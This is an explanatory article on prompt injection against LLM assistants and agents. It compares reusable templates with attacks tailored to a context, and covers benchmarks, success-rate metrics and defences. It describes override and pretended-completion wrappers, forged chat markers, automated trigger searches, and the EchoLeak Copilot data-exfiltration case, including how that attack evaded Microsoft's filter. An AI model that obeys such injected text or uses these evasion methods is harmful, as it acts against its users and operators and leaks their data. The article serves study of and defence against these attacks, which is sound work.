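# Context-agnostic and context-aware prompt injection: reusable templates against tailored attacks

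## Prompt injection and the parts of an injected text

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. An attacker puts text where the model will read it, and the model follows that text against the wishes of its user or of the company that runs it. The text may be in a web page, an email, a shared file or the output of another program. A context-agnostic injection is written once and reused everywhere, with no knowledge of the particular document or user it will meet. A context-aware injection has its wording or goal fitted to a particular document, task or user. Comparing the two mostly means comparing success rates, which depend on which part of the injected text a study varied and what it counted as a success.

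### One sequence of text

Suppose an assistant summarises email. Its operator, the company that runs it, has given it standing instructions to keep summaries short and to search the mailbox or send messages only when the user asks. A user asks for a summary of the latest message from her building manager, which says the water will be off on Thursday morning. The software fetches the message and passes the model one sequence of text containing the operator's instructions, the user's request and the email, in that order, with markers to show where each begins.

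The markers give only weak separation. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this arrangement with ordinary programs, which take different inputs through separate interfaces. An agent, a model that can use tools and act over several steps, holds all its inputs in a single memory, where nothing isolates trusted text from untrusted text. Developers do rank these inputs. In the vendor documents summarised in *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), the operator's instructions outrank the user's, and emails, web pages and tool results have no authority. But the model only learns this ranking in training, and ordinary content is full of instructions whose wording doesn't show whether the model should act on them. For example, the building manager may ask residents to fill a kettle on Wednesday night. A model asked for a summary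 should report the request without acting on it, but a user who had said "deal with whatever the manager needs" would want a reminder in her calendar.

Older systems also mixed commands with data. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares the flaw to one in early payphones, which signalled that a caller had hung up by sending a 2600-hertz tone down the same line that carried the voices. A toy whistle from a cereal box made the same tone, and people used it to call for free. Phone companies fixed the problem by moving the signals to a separate channel, and database programmers later did something similar against SQL injection, in which an attacker hides a database command in a search term. Language models have no equally clean fix, because commands and data both arrive as ordinary language and the model has to read them together to be useful. *ASIDE* (2025) tries to build in a separation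 anyway. A standard model represents a word identically whether it belongs to an instruction or to data, and *ASIDE* rotates the representation of the data so that the two differ from the first step.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained small classifiers on models' internal states to detect which source a model attributes a passage to. When text written in a user's style was marked as tool output, the classifiers still gave an average probability of 76 to 88% that the model treated it as user text. In a second experiment, they kept one harmful command fixed, varied only the text around it, and ran 1,000 attempts against an agent that was summarising web pages. The command succeeded 2% of the time when it registered least strongly as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly. A model may also refuse because it recognises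 a familiar attack, which Ye and colleagues think explains much of today's resistance. They probed four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the mechanism in the largest commercial systems is still partly a guess.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Perez and Ribeiro (2022) made the first formal study of prompt injection in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. They showed that simple handwritten inputs could make GPT-3 perform the attacker's task instead of the application's (goal hijacking) or print the application's instructions (prompt leaking). Both are direct injections because the attacker is the person typing the input.

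In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker can inject a prompt without taking part in the conversation. They planted text in sources that a model was likely to retrieve, and demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on applications built with GPT-4. Text hidden from human visitors to a web page still affected Bing's sidebar when it read the page. An attacker can also email the text to someone whose assistant will process it. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the text arrives through third-party content, and the victim may only have asked for a summary. It has also been confirmed outside the laboratory. Damianakis and Psounis list an exploit, EchoLeak, that could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking on anything.

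They also write the model's input as ⟨*s*, *u*, *d*⟩, where *s* is the operator's instructions, *u* the user's message and *d* the outside data. Direct injection places the attacker's text in *u*, and indirect injection places it in *d*.

Jailbreaking is a different attack from prompt injection, though people often confuse the terms. A jailbreak tries to extract content that the model's safety training has taught it to refuse. Chen, Piet and colleagues point out that it needs only two parties, a provider and a user who is trying to break the provider's rules. Injection involves a third, because the attacker's text has to override instructions that somebody else gave. The injected text may be harmless in itself. In their example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a résumé telling the screening model to output the top score, and a score contains nothing that a filter for dangerous content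 would flag. The categories can overlap, since an injection may ask for forbidden content, but Damianakis and Psounis do not count an attack as an injection unless there is an operator's or user's instruction to override.

### Carrier, request and wrapper

Suppose the email about the water shut-off comes from an attacker, who has added a passage meant for the assistant. The notice about the water is the carrier, the document that delivers the injection. The request is the part of the added passage that states what the attacker wants, such as for the assistant to forward the user's latest bank statement to an outside address. The rest of the passage is the wrapper, which is meant to make the assistant obey the request. It might present the request as the user's own afterthought, or as a step needed to complete the summary.

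An injection can be a bare request with no wrapper, and this sometimes works. If there is a wrapper, an attacker can often reuse it. A template is a wrapper with a slot for the request, and perhaps a few for names, that the attacker pastes into many carriers.

Researchers use different terms for these parts. *Neural Exec* (Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso, 2024) divides an injection into a "payload" and an "execution trigger", which correspond to the request and the wrapper. The paper's contribution was an automated search for execution triggers. It helps to reserve "trigger" for wrappers found by such a search, which are often unreadable to people.

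### Two benchmarks

Much of the evidence on prompt injection comes from two sets of tests. One is *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), which combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker requests to get 1,054 cases. These cover direct harm, such as unlocking a front door, and theft of private data. Each case begins just after the agent has fetched outside content. The benchmark supplies a simulated tool result containing the attacker's request and checks what the agent does next. Every case has a base version, with only the request, and an enhanced version, with one fixed wrapper in front of it. The wrapper raised the attack success rate from 24% to 47% against an agent built on GPT-4, but lowered it from 11% to 3% against Claude 2.

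*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes four simulated environments in which an agent must choose its own tools and finish the user's task while some of what it reads contains injections. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker tasks. Pairing them within each environment gives 629 security cases (240 in an office suite, 105 in a Slack workspace, 140 in a travel agency and 144 in a bank). Ordinary code then checks the environment to see, for example, whether an email was sent or money was transferred. The designers preferred this to using another language model as the judge, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. AgentDojo has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairs, so AgentDojo percentages from different years may not be based on the same cases.

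### Counting successes

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attacker achieves the goal. The two definitions can give very different rates. For example, if a tester tries three wrappers on each of four emails containing the same request, there are 12 attempts but four test cases.

| Email | Wrapper 1 | Wrapper 2 | Wrapper 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | success | success | success |
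| B | failure | success | failure |
| C | failure | failure | success |
| D | failure | failure | failure |

Five of the twelve attempts succeed, so the ASR per attempt is 42%. A tester who had only wrapper 1 would report one success in four test cases, or 25%. If an email counts as broken when any of the three wrappers works, the rate is three in four, or 75%. Debenedetti and colleagues use this last rule to represent an attacker who deploys the best available attack for each case. The 75% rate is right for an attacker who can send three emails, but too high for one who gets a single try and cannot tell in advance which wrapper to pick.

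Excluding attempts from the denominator also changes the success rate. If two of the attempts on email D had ended in garbled output and the tester dropped them, the rate per attempt would rise to five in ten. Zhan and colleagues drop such outputs from their main figure, which they call ASR-valid, and report the rate over all outputs separately. Their data-theft cases also have two stages. The GPT-4 agent fetched the private data in 32.7% of valid base cases and, having fetched it, sent it on 97.7% of the time. The complete theft succeeded in 31.9% of cases, so quoting only the 97.7% figure would make the attack seem far more successful than it was.

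A model's output varies from run to run, so an attack that fails once may succeed when repeated. Perez and Ribeiro already noted that an attacker could exploit this randomness in GPT-3. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports later tests by the security firm Gray Swan on an Anthropic model, in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% of the time, and a hundred attempts 63%. If every attempt were independent and had the same 4.7% chance, ten would succeed about 38% of the time and a hundred more than 99%. The measured success rate levels off far earlier, which suggests that some cases give way fairly easily and others hardly at all. Researchers therefore have to measure the success rate over a hundred attempts, because they can't calculate it from the single-attempt rate.

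A low attack success rate also doesn't show that most environments resisted attack. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker, one that revises its attack in response to how the target behaves, 100 attempts in each browser environment and reported the share of all attempts that succeeded. For Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, that share was 1.4%. If one attempt succeeded in each environment, the rate would be only 1%, even though the attacker had broken every environment. A few very weak environments could produce the same rate.

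Attack success rates also don't measure whether the user's task gets done. AgentDojo defines utility under attack as the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task correctly and without any harmful side effect. Benign utility is the share of user tasks it completes when nobody is attacking. Suppose that, with wrapper 1, the assistant summarises B and C properly but refuses to process D. The ASR is 25% and utility under attack is 50%, and D counts as a success in neither. An assistant that refused every email would have an ASR of 0% but be useless. Most of the models that Debenedetti and colleagues tested lost 10 to 25 percentage points of utility when attacked.

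### The main defences

A filter reads incoming text and blocks, removes or flags what looks like an injection. AgentDojo's original tests used a small classifier as a filter. It checked each tool result and stopped the agent when it found something suspicious, but it too often mistook harmless text for an injection.

Other defences change only the prompt. A developer can put delimiters around outside content and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them, or repeat the user's request after every tool result so that the legitimate instruction is also the most recent one. Debenedetti and colleagues found that repetition worked reasonably well against their own attack but doubted it would hold up against an adaptive one.

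Another defence is to train the model itself. StruQ, by Chen and colleagues, separates instructions from data with reserved markers, removes imitations of those markers from the data, and trains the model on examples where it must ignore extra instructions in the data. Handwritten attacks then succeeded less than 2% of the time, but triggers from a strong search method still worked in 58% of cases on a Llama model, down from 97%. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, attributed this remaining weakness to training that showed the model only the right answer. SecAlign shows the model both a right answer and a wrong one that responds to the injection, and trains it to prefer the right one. This cut the success rate to 0% for handwritten attacks and below 10% for most search-based ones. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) later broke defences of this kind with attacks designed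 around the models' architecture.

The remaining approach is to limit what the model can do if it is fooled. In AgentDojo's tool filter, the agent picks the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted text. An email assistant that has picked only the reading tool cannot forward a bank statement, however persuasive the wrapper. The filter cut the ASR to 7.5%. It fails when the user's task already needs the tools that the attacker wants, as in 17% of the test cases. It also cannot stop an injection that only changes the answer, such as one that makes the summary say the water will be off on Friday, because that attack needs no tools.

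## What makes an injection context-agnostic or context-aware

Suppose two attackers want the email assistant to forward a bank statement, and both hide their text in the notice about the water shut-off. One pastes in a passage that has worked on other assistants. The other reads the notice first and writes that the building manager needs the bank statement before Thursday. Both passages contain the same request, but only the second is based on the contents of the notice.

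Let *x* be the injected text, *g* the attacker's goal, *k* what the attacker knows about the particular target, and *A* the person, template or program that produces the text. A context-agnostic injection is *x* = *A*(*g*), and a context-aware one is *x* = *A*(*g*, *k*). An injection is context-agnostic if the attacker, with the same goal, would have written the same text for a different document, task or user. Knowledge the attacker has but doesn't use doesn't make an injection context-aware, and neither does a chance fit with the target, such as a stock passage about an overdue payment ending up in an invoice.

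Published definitions are often narrower. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines context-aware injection for tasks in which the agent has to read something before it can decide what to do. The agent's next action is *a*ₜ = π(*q*, *C*ₜ), where *q* is the user's request and *C*ₜ is everything the agent has read so far. The attacker adds text to an item in *C*ₜ that the task relies on, to change the decision that this item should inform. The attack succeeds if the agent's next action is not equivalent to the one it would have taken without the added text. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to pay her latest electricity bill, and the attacker hides a note in the bill requesting a second payment of the same amount to another account, as a service charge.

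In their survey of attacks on agents, Wang and colleagues use the term in much the same way, and they found no such attacks in five common benchmarks, including AgentDojo and InjecAgent. The passage about what the manager needs before Thursday probably wouldn't count for either group, because forwarding a bank statement has nothing to do with summarising a notice. The passage still counts as *A*(*g*, *k*), because the attacker had to read the notice to write it.

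### What the attacker can know

At the lowest level, *k* is empty, and the attacker knows only that some language model may read the text. At the next level, the attacker also knows the kind of application. Damianakis and Psounis assume an attacker who knows whether the target is a chatbot, an assistant or an agent, but hasn't seen its exact instructions. A company's marketing usually reveals which kind of application it is.

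An attacker often knows the carrier because they wrote it, as when a vendor writes its own invoice. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) describes an attacker who has a legitimate role, such as vendor, seller or contributor to a software project, and can place text only where that role normally can.

The attacker rarely sees the user's request, but the carrier narrows the possibilities. For example, people mostly ask an assistant to pay, summarise or file an invoice. Sometimes the user's request is a response to the carrier. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on coding agents that work with GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The attacker posts a public issue that looks like an ordinary problem report, and the user then asks the agent to deal with it. An attacker who can't guess the task can write a condition into the text, so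 that the injected request applies only if the user asks for, say, a payment.

A further level is knowledge of the agent's tools, which an attacker can get from documentation, from published source code or by using the same product. This knowledge may not help much, judging by the results for AgentDojo's templates. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) reports that on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a template that draws on knowledge of the tools succeeded in 15.5% of 949 cases, while the standard one succeeded in 23.6%. The two were almost level on GPT-4.1 nano, at about 20%, and the template with tool knowledge was slightly ahead on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

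The user's earlier conversation with the agent is the hardest thing for an attacker to learn. *ContextLure* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can read that conversation but not change it, perhaps through a malicious plug-in or a compromised retrieval system. That is a strong assumption, and an attacker with such access may not need an injection to steal the user's data.

An attacker can have one of these levels of knowledge without another. A stranger who studies an open-source coding agent may know every tool it has and nothing about what any user is doing with it. A colleague of the victim may know what the victim is using the agent for but nothing about its tools.

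### Fit to the context, the model and the defence

An injection can also depend on the model that will read it, *m*, and the defence it has to get past, *d*, so the full expression is *x* = *A*(*g*, *k*, *m*, *d*). A text can depend heavily on *m* or *d* without depending on *k*. For example, forged role markers imitate the markers that one family of models uses to separate speakers, so they suit that family and almost any document. *TopicAttack* (2025) describes the opposite case, in which the attacker knows the web page but not the model, the defence or the real markers. The attacker fits the wording to the page and makes up generic markers.

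Papers often call attackers white-box if they can see the model's internals and black-box if they can't. Of the 37 attack papers in Wang and colleagues' survey, 28 assume black-box access and 9 assume white-box access. The labels don't indicate whether the attacker has read the document, so a black-box attack may still be closely tailored to it.

Fit to the defence is easier to confuse with fit to the context, because innocuous wording can serve both. A message that sounds like ordinary office mail may get past a filter in any office, whatever the office is working on. An attacker can also prepare for a defence without knowing whether the target uses it. For example, the injections in *TopicAttack* include a passage meant to counter defences that repeat the user's request, in case the developer has added one.

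An injection's wording and its goal can be tailored to the context independently. The passage about what the manager needs before Thursday has tailored wording but a generic goal, since a bank statement is worth stealing regardless of what the notice says. An injection that makes the summary give Friday as the day of the shut-off has a tailored goal, though its wording might be generic. This second example is a near-target injection, which is meant to produce a wrong result that resembles the legitimate answer.

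Chang and colleagues make a related distinction between off-topic and on-topic injections. If the user wants an invoice summarised, an instruction to advertise an unrelated product is off-topic and an instruction to report a lower total is on-topic. They also count the GitHub attack as on-topic, because its malicious steps use the workflow the user asked for. But its goal was to copy material from private projects into a public one, which would have been just as useful to the attacker whatever problem the issue described. The attack was fitted to its context mostly through its wording, which the on-topic label doesn't show.

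Their labels also depend on both the text and the user's task. If the user asks for something else, an on-topic injection may become off-topic even though the attacker has changed nothing. *A*(*g*, *k*) describes how the attacker wrote the text, so it stays the same. The drawback is that an outsider who finds a single injection often can't tell what the attacker used to write it.

### Hard cases

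AgentDojo's standard template presents the request as an important message from the user to the model, with slots for the request and for both their names. The model's name is fit to the model. The user's name is a fact about the target, so on a strict reading the completed template is context-aware, but only barely. Debenedetti and colleagues tried it on GPT-4o with different names filled in:

| Names in the template | ASR |
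|---|---|
| Neither | 45.8% |
| Correct user only | 46.1% |
| Correct model only | 44.8% |
| Both correct | 47.7% |
| Wrong user only | 23.2% |
| Wrong model only | 23.7% |

The gain from two correct names is smaller than the margin of error of about four percentage points, but one wrong name halves the success rate. Taking the figures at face value, an attacker would have to be about 99% sure of the user's name to benefit from including it.

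AgentDojo also uses knowledge of the user's task that never appears in the injection's text. Its software looks up which tools the task requires and places the injection in their output, where the agent should come across it. The placement therefore depends on the task, even though the wording is generic. A real attacker who posts the same text on a web page can't be sure that an agent will visit the page.

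An injection can have both context-agnostic and context-aware parts. For example, an attacker could put a context-agnostic trigger, one that works across many documents, around a context-aware request to change the day in this one notice. Neither label would describe the whole injection. The same text can also be context-aware for its original target and context-agnostic when the attacker reuses it on another. The generator that Chen, Zhang and Tramèr built takes the goal and the user's task as inputs, so its output is context-aware for that task. They then tried finished outputs on tasks and models that weren't used in the search. The text is context-agnostic for those new targets because it was generated without any information about them.

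An attacker can use a language model to tailor text to a carrier without reading it. In *TopicAttack*, GPT-4o receives a web page and the attacker's request, and writes an invented conversation that moves gradually from the subject of the page to that of the request. The attacker reuses the same procedure *A*, but each page produces a different text *x*, so the injection is context-aware.

A fixed injection can also produce tailored recommendations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, studied providers who add instructions to their own product descriptions. The provider writes the text in advance, knowing nothing about any user. The instructions tell a personal agent to search what it already knows about its user for reasons to choose the product, so the agent tailors each recommendation itself. With GPT-5 as the agent and six language models playing the users,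 the share of trials in which the user chose the product rose, on average, by 77, 47 and 34 percentage points in three test environments. Real users might be harder to steer.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, produced a working attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw in May. The details became public on 11 June. Microsoft said there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack against real victims (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*).

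The attacker in their account can't use the victim's Copilot and has no access inside the company, but can email an employee. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material and follows the email's instructions to put confidential details into the web address of an image. The employee's software automatically loads the image, which sends the details to the attacker.

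Most of the EchoLeak attack was designed to get past Copilot's particular defences. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains that the email's instructions were addressed to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, which got the email past Microsoft's injection filter. The attack also needed a style of link that Copilot failed to remove from its answers, and a Microsoft service that could pass a request on to an outside server.

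The email depended far less on who received it. Copilot would retrieve it only if it resembled the employee's question, so Aim Labs wrote a long email with sections on common workplace subjects, such as onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions in each. Ravia expects a short email written to match an employee's likely question to work rather poorly, because it would resemble only a narrow range of questions. The attacker didn't need to know what secrets the company had either, because the instructions told Copilot to pick out the most sensitive information available to it. In principle, the same email would have worked on employees of many companies. It was tailored closely to one product and its defences, but *k* included little more than the fact that the victim worked in an office and used Copilot.

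### Why success rates at different levels aren't comparable

Context-agnostic and context-aware are therefore two ends of a scale. A stock passage in the water notice is at the context-agnostic end. Adding the user's name makes it slightly more context-aware, and mentioning Thursday's shut-off moves it further in that direction. A request to change the day in the summary is close to the context-aware end, because it would make no sense in most other emails. The scale is rough, since nobody can say whether an attacker who knows the tools but not the carrier knows more than one who knows the carrier but not the tools.

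Published threat models are spread along most of it:

| Source | What the attacker knows or sees | Limits on the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Damianakis and Psounis | The kind of application | Hasn't seen the operator's exact instructions |
| Reddy and Gujral | The product, and that the employee uses it at least occasionally | Can't query the victim's Copilot |
| *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* | The attacker's own product | Knows nothing about the user |
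| *TopicAttack* | The carrier | Doesn't know the request, model or defence |
| *Beyond Instruction Override* | The environment's public structure and the decisions its content may affect | Doesn't know the exact task or see private records |
| Weng and colleagues | The task and the item it relies on | Can only add text to what the agent reads |
| Chen, Zhang and Tramèr | The user's task, and whether each trial attack worked | Can't see the model's internals |
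| Han and colleagues | The user's earlier conversation | Can't change it, and gets one injection |

A success rate for a tailored attack usually assumes that the attacker's information is right. *Beyond Instruction Override* states this assumption explicitly. Its attacker can't be sure that the user's task will reach the decision under attack, so each test case supplies a task that does, and the success rate applies only to such tasks. Suppose an attack works 60% of the time on these tasks, but only one user in five sets one, and the attack fails for everyone else. Its success rate across all users is 12%, which is lower than that of a template that works 15% of the time on any task. An attacker who sends the same text to everybody would therefore do better with the template, while one who can pick a victim with a suitable task would do better with the tailored attack.

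Tailored attacks often have advantages besides knowing the user's task. The text that Chen, Zhang and Tramèr generated for each case succeeded 58% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23.6% for the best template. Their generator saw the user's task, but it could also use up to 260 trial runs on each case, while the template stayed the same. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap came from knowing the task and how much from the trial runs.

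Comparing figures from different benchmarks can make tailored attacks look weaker than templates. The context-aware injections that Weng and colleagues collected succeeded in 28.8% of 320 cases when the agent had no added defence, well below the 47.7% that AgentDojo's template achieved against GPT-4o. The tasks and the attackers' goals were different, so the gap is not evidence that tailoring weakens an attack. To measure the value of context, researchers must keep the model, tasks, goals and number of attempts the same and change only what the attacker knows, as Debenedetti and colleagues did with the names.

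## Reusable templates and how they are built

A template has to work in documents that its author has never read. It cannot refer to details specific to one document, so it has to exploit something about the model that stays the same across documents. Attackers have exploited models' tendency to follow plain commands, their reliance on the markers that separate one speaker from another, and their sensitivity to odd strings of characters that a computer search can find.

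### Hand-written patterns

The oldest templates are a few lines of ordinary English. In one pattern, the override that Perez and Ribeiro studied in 2022, the attacker tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions, relying on its training to do as it is told. In another, the attacker writes as if the task were finished, so that the text that follows looks like a new task. Attackers also put line breaks or a row of identical characters before the request. Pasquini and colleagues explain that a line break signals the end of a context to a model, much as the end of a paragraph does to a reader.

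Liu and colleagues joined these patterns into a "combined attack" in 2024. In the notice about the water shut-off, it would consist of a line break, a claim that the task is complete, an instruction to ignore everything earlier, and then the request for the bank statement. The same lines would fit as well at the end of an invoice.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, tested the patterns on agents built on two small models. Their attacker offers the agent a malicious tool and hides the injection in the tool's description, which the agent reads when deciding what to use. An attack succeeds if the agent picks that tool at one particular step of a longer task. Their seven scenarios contain 52 test cases, and pooling them gives these success rates:

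| Wrapper | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a command | 25% | 56% |
| Separator characters | 21% | 52% |
| Override | 6% | 21% |
| Pretended completion | 15% | 48% |
| Combined attack | 19% | 62% |

No wrapper beat the bare command on Qwen, and on Llama only the combined attack did, by three cases in 52. The override did far worse than the rest on both models, probably because it is the best-known pattern and defences such as StruQ train models to resist attacks of this kind. The test can't confirm this, because a command to ignore earlier instructions may also look out of place in a tool description.

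A pattern's success also depends on where in the task it appears. In a 20-step task, three of the patterns worked well against Llama at the first step, but their success dropped sharply after that and stayed low. Qwen-2.5 and OpenAI's o3-mini resisted them almost completely from the start.

### How varied templates are

Damianakis and Psounis collected 868,374 records from twenty public datasets and removed exact duplicates, which left 444,498 distinct attack instructions. Where they could identify the request within a record, they replaced it with a placeholder and kept the result as a template. This produced 63,529 distinct templates, of which 58,866 come from LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant, and the other 4,663 come from thirteen benchmarks.

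These counts overstate the variety because two records count as different if a single character differs. Of the 4,663 benchmark templates, 2,000 come from Agent Security Bench, which combined five wrappers with 400 tool names.

Damianakis and Psounis classified the templates by what the attacker changes while the request stays the same. They distinguish six mechanisms, and one template can use several. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled all the benchmark templates and a sample of 4,000 from the contest. Damianakis then labelled 300 of them without seeing the model's answers, and their labels matched on 97.7% of the individual decisions.

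| What the wrapper changes | Example | Benchmarks | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction itself | An override | 99% | 99% |
| The apparent source | A fake speaker marker | 35% | 76% |
| Legibility | Encoded or reworded text | 5% | 69% |
| The reason to comply | A claim of authority | 29% | 67% |
| The situation | A role for the model to play | 14% | 4% |
| The form of the response | A ban on refusing | 8% | 12% |

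AgentDojo's standard template combines three of these. It adds a step to the user's task (the instruction), wraps the message in a tag that presents it as a notice to the model (the apparent source), and claims that the user wrote it (the reason to comply).

The median benchmark template combines three techniques from two mechanisms, and 77% of these templates use only one or two mechanisms. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that attacks usually combine several techniques from a few mechanisms. This describes the templates researchers collect better than it describes attacks on a working defence, since only 23% of the contest templates kept to one or two mechanisms. Contestants could see whether their attempts worked, which probably pushed them towards disguise and false sources. But they were all attacking an email assistant, and the sample over-represents attempts that got the assistant to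 call its email function, so some of the difference may come from the setting and the sampling.

None of these shares measures effectiveness. Only 1.4% of the distinct contest submissions achieved their goal.

### Forged conversation structure

An attacker can fake the source of a passage most convincingly by copying the model's chat format, the markers that separate the operator's instructions, user messages, replies and tool results. If an application passes the model a web page that contains these markers, part of the page can look like an instruction from the operator.

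*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) compared four versions of each injection. The plain version puts an attention-grabbing sentence before the request. The forged version uses the same words, but encloses the sentence in the operator's markers and the request in the user's markers. The other two embed the request in an invented seven-turn conversation in which a user and an assistant gradually agree to it. One writes the conversation as plain text and the other uses forged markers. GPT-4.1 wrote a conversation for each request without seeing the user's task, so all four versions are context-agnostic.

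These are the average success rates on six models with public chat formats. The AgentDojo tests cover the Slack, travel and banking environments.

| Injection | InjecAgent | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Request, plain text | 15.1% | 5.2% |
| Request, forged markers | 45.9% | 32.1% |
| Conversation, plain text | 7.7% | 20.0% |
| Conversation, forged markers | 52.3% | 39.0% |

Forged markers raised the average in every comparison. The invented conversation raised it in three out of four, the exception being the plain-text conversation on InjecAgent, which did worse than the plain request. In the most striking case, GLM-4.5 never followed the plain request on InjecAgent but followed it 57.3% of the time inside forged markers. Evidently, a model can learn to ignore a sentence in a tool result and still follow it when it seems to come from someone else. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that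 a command succeeds far more often when the model registers it as the user's text.

The gain from forging markers depended on the model's format. Grok-2 puts only a light separator between speakers, which leaves an attacker little to forge, and the attack's success rate rose by about one percentage point on InjecAgent, though it rose by 13 on AgentDojo. Forged markers can also make an attack easier to notice, because they distract the agent from the user's task. Kimi-K2 completed 71.5% of users' AgentDojo tasks under the plain attack, but 35.0% when the markers were forged.

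An attacker has to know a model's format to copy it. Developers of open-weight models publish their formats, but most companies with closed models do not. Chang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often the more closely the forged format resembled the target's, so a guess can work if it is close enough.

*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes injected text that closes the tool result early, then adds a fake assistant reply and a new request that appears to come from the user. A program called Phantom automates the search for markers that make a particular closed model treat this false history as real.

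Phantom starts with the published formats of open models. A language model writes variations on them, and simple rules alter details such as boundary markers and escape characters. A small model then learns to compress each format into a short list of numbers and to rebuild the format from that list. Similar formats get similar numbers, so Phantom can search gradually instead of jumping between unrelated pieces of text. It tests some of these lists, fits a statistical model that predicts how well untested ones would do, and then tries the one with the greatest expected improvement. To save queries, it scores candidates with a simpler check based on counting the invented turns, instead of running the full attack each time.

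On AgentDojo, Phantom succeeded 79.8% of the time on average against seven closed-source agents, including some built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3. The result isn't directly comparable with the 32.1% for forged markers in *ChatInject*, because the models differed and Phantom could learn from its targets' responses. Deng and colleagues also examined 942 commercial agents and found more than 70 vulnerabilities, which the vendors confirmed.

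The natural defence is to delete chat markers from outside text, as StruQ does, or to encode the real ones so that ordinary text cannot reproduce them. Either measure stops exact copies, but Chang and colleagues report that their attack still works when the markers are altered in ways that would get them past a rule-based check. The model has learned to associate authority with a general style of formatting, so an approximate copy can be enough.

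### The objective behind a universal trigger

A search for triggers needs a score to improve. Johnson, Pham and Le (2025), in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, give the score for an attacker who wants one trigger, *z*, to work in *n* different contexts. The attacker looks for the *z* that minimises

−Σᵢ log *p*(*y* | *b*ᵢ, *z*, *a*ᵢ), summed over *i* = 1, …, *n*.

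Here *y* is the target output, such as a command to click on an advertisement. In context *i*, *b*ᵢ is the text before the trigger, *a*ᵢ is the text after it, and *p* is the probability that the model produces *y* given *b*ᵢ, the trigger and *a*ᵢ, in that order. The loss, −log *p*, is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *y* becomes less likely.

Suppose there are two contexts and a search has found three candidate triggers:

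| Trigger | Loss in context 1 | Loss in context 2 | Average loss | Probability of *y* in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.10 | 82%, 14% |
| B | 2.1 | 0.3 | 1.20 | 12%, 74% |
| C | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 45%, 41% |

An attacker who can use a different trigger in each context picks A for context 1 and B for context 2, for an average loss of 0.25. An attacker who must use the same trigger in both picks C, for an average loss of 0.85. Because *p* = e^(−loss), the chance of success falls from 82% to 45% in context 1 and from 74% to 41% in context 2. Requiring a universal trigger adds 0.60 to the average loss because C has to work in both contexts and can't exploit the peculiarities of either.

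However, A is the better shared trigger if the two contexts are equally common and the attacker gets one try, since it succeeds 48% of the time on average and C only 43%. The objective favours C because the logarithm heavily penalises very low probabilities, so a trigger that works moderately well everywhere scores better than one that works very well in half the contexts and hardly at all in the rest. A longer search might reduce the success lost by sharing a trigger, if it found a fourth one with a low loss in both contexts.

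### Triggers found by search

Johnson, Pham and Le used a search method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 for jailbreaking. Pasquini and colleagues had already adapted it for prompt injection in *Neural Exec*. The search starts with a string of tokens (words and word fragments). At each step, it uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would lower the loss, tests a batch of the most promising ones on the model, and keeps the best. Only someone with the model's weights can calculate these gradients.

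*Neural Exec* tried to find wrappers that work with any request, so its target output is whatever the model would have answered if the attacker's request had been the entire prompt. The search used about 50,000 requests and parts that could be combined into roughly a million prompts. For each of four open models, it produced a trigger with 15 tokens before the request and five after. On 100 new combinations of prompt and request, the triggers succeeded 91% of the time on average, and on each model they succeeded at least twice as often as the best of 12 handwritten wrappers. Successes include cases in which the model did both the attacker's task and the original one.

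The triggers resemble fragments of code, with stray brackets and comment marks. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that the comment marks act as a short instruction to ignore the surrounding text, since programmers use them to mark text that a computer should skip. The search also rediscovered forged structure, producing strings that resembled the models' chat markers even though Pasquini and colleagues had banned the exact markers. They then used some of these patterns to write a template by hand, and it beat the earlier handwritten ones on all five models they tried, including GPT-4. Two searches with the same settings can produce triggers that share only 5% of their tokens, so a list of known triggers would be a weak defence.

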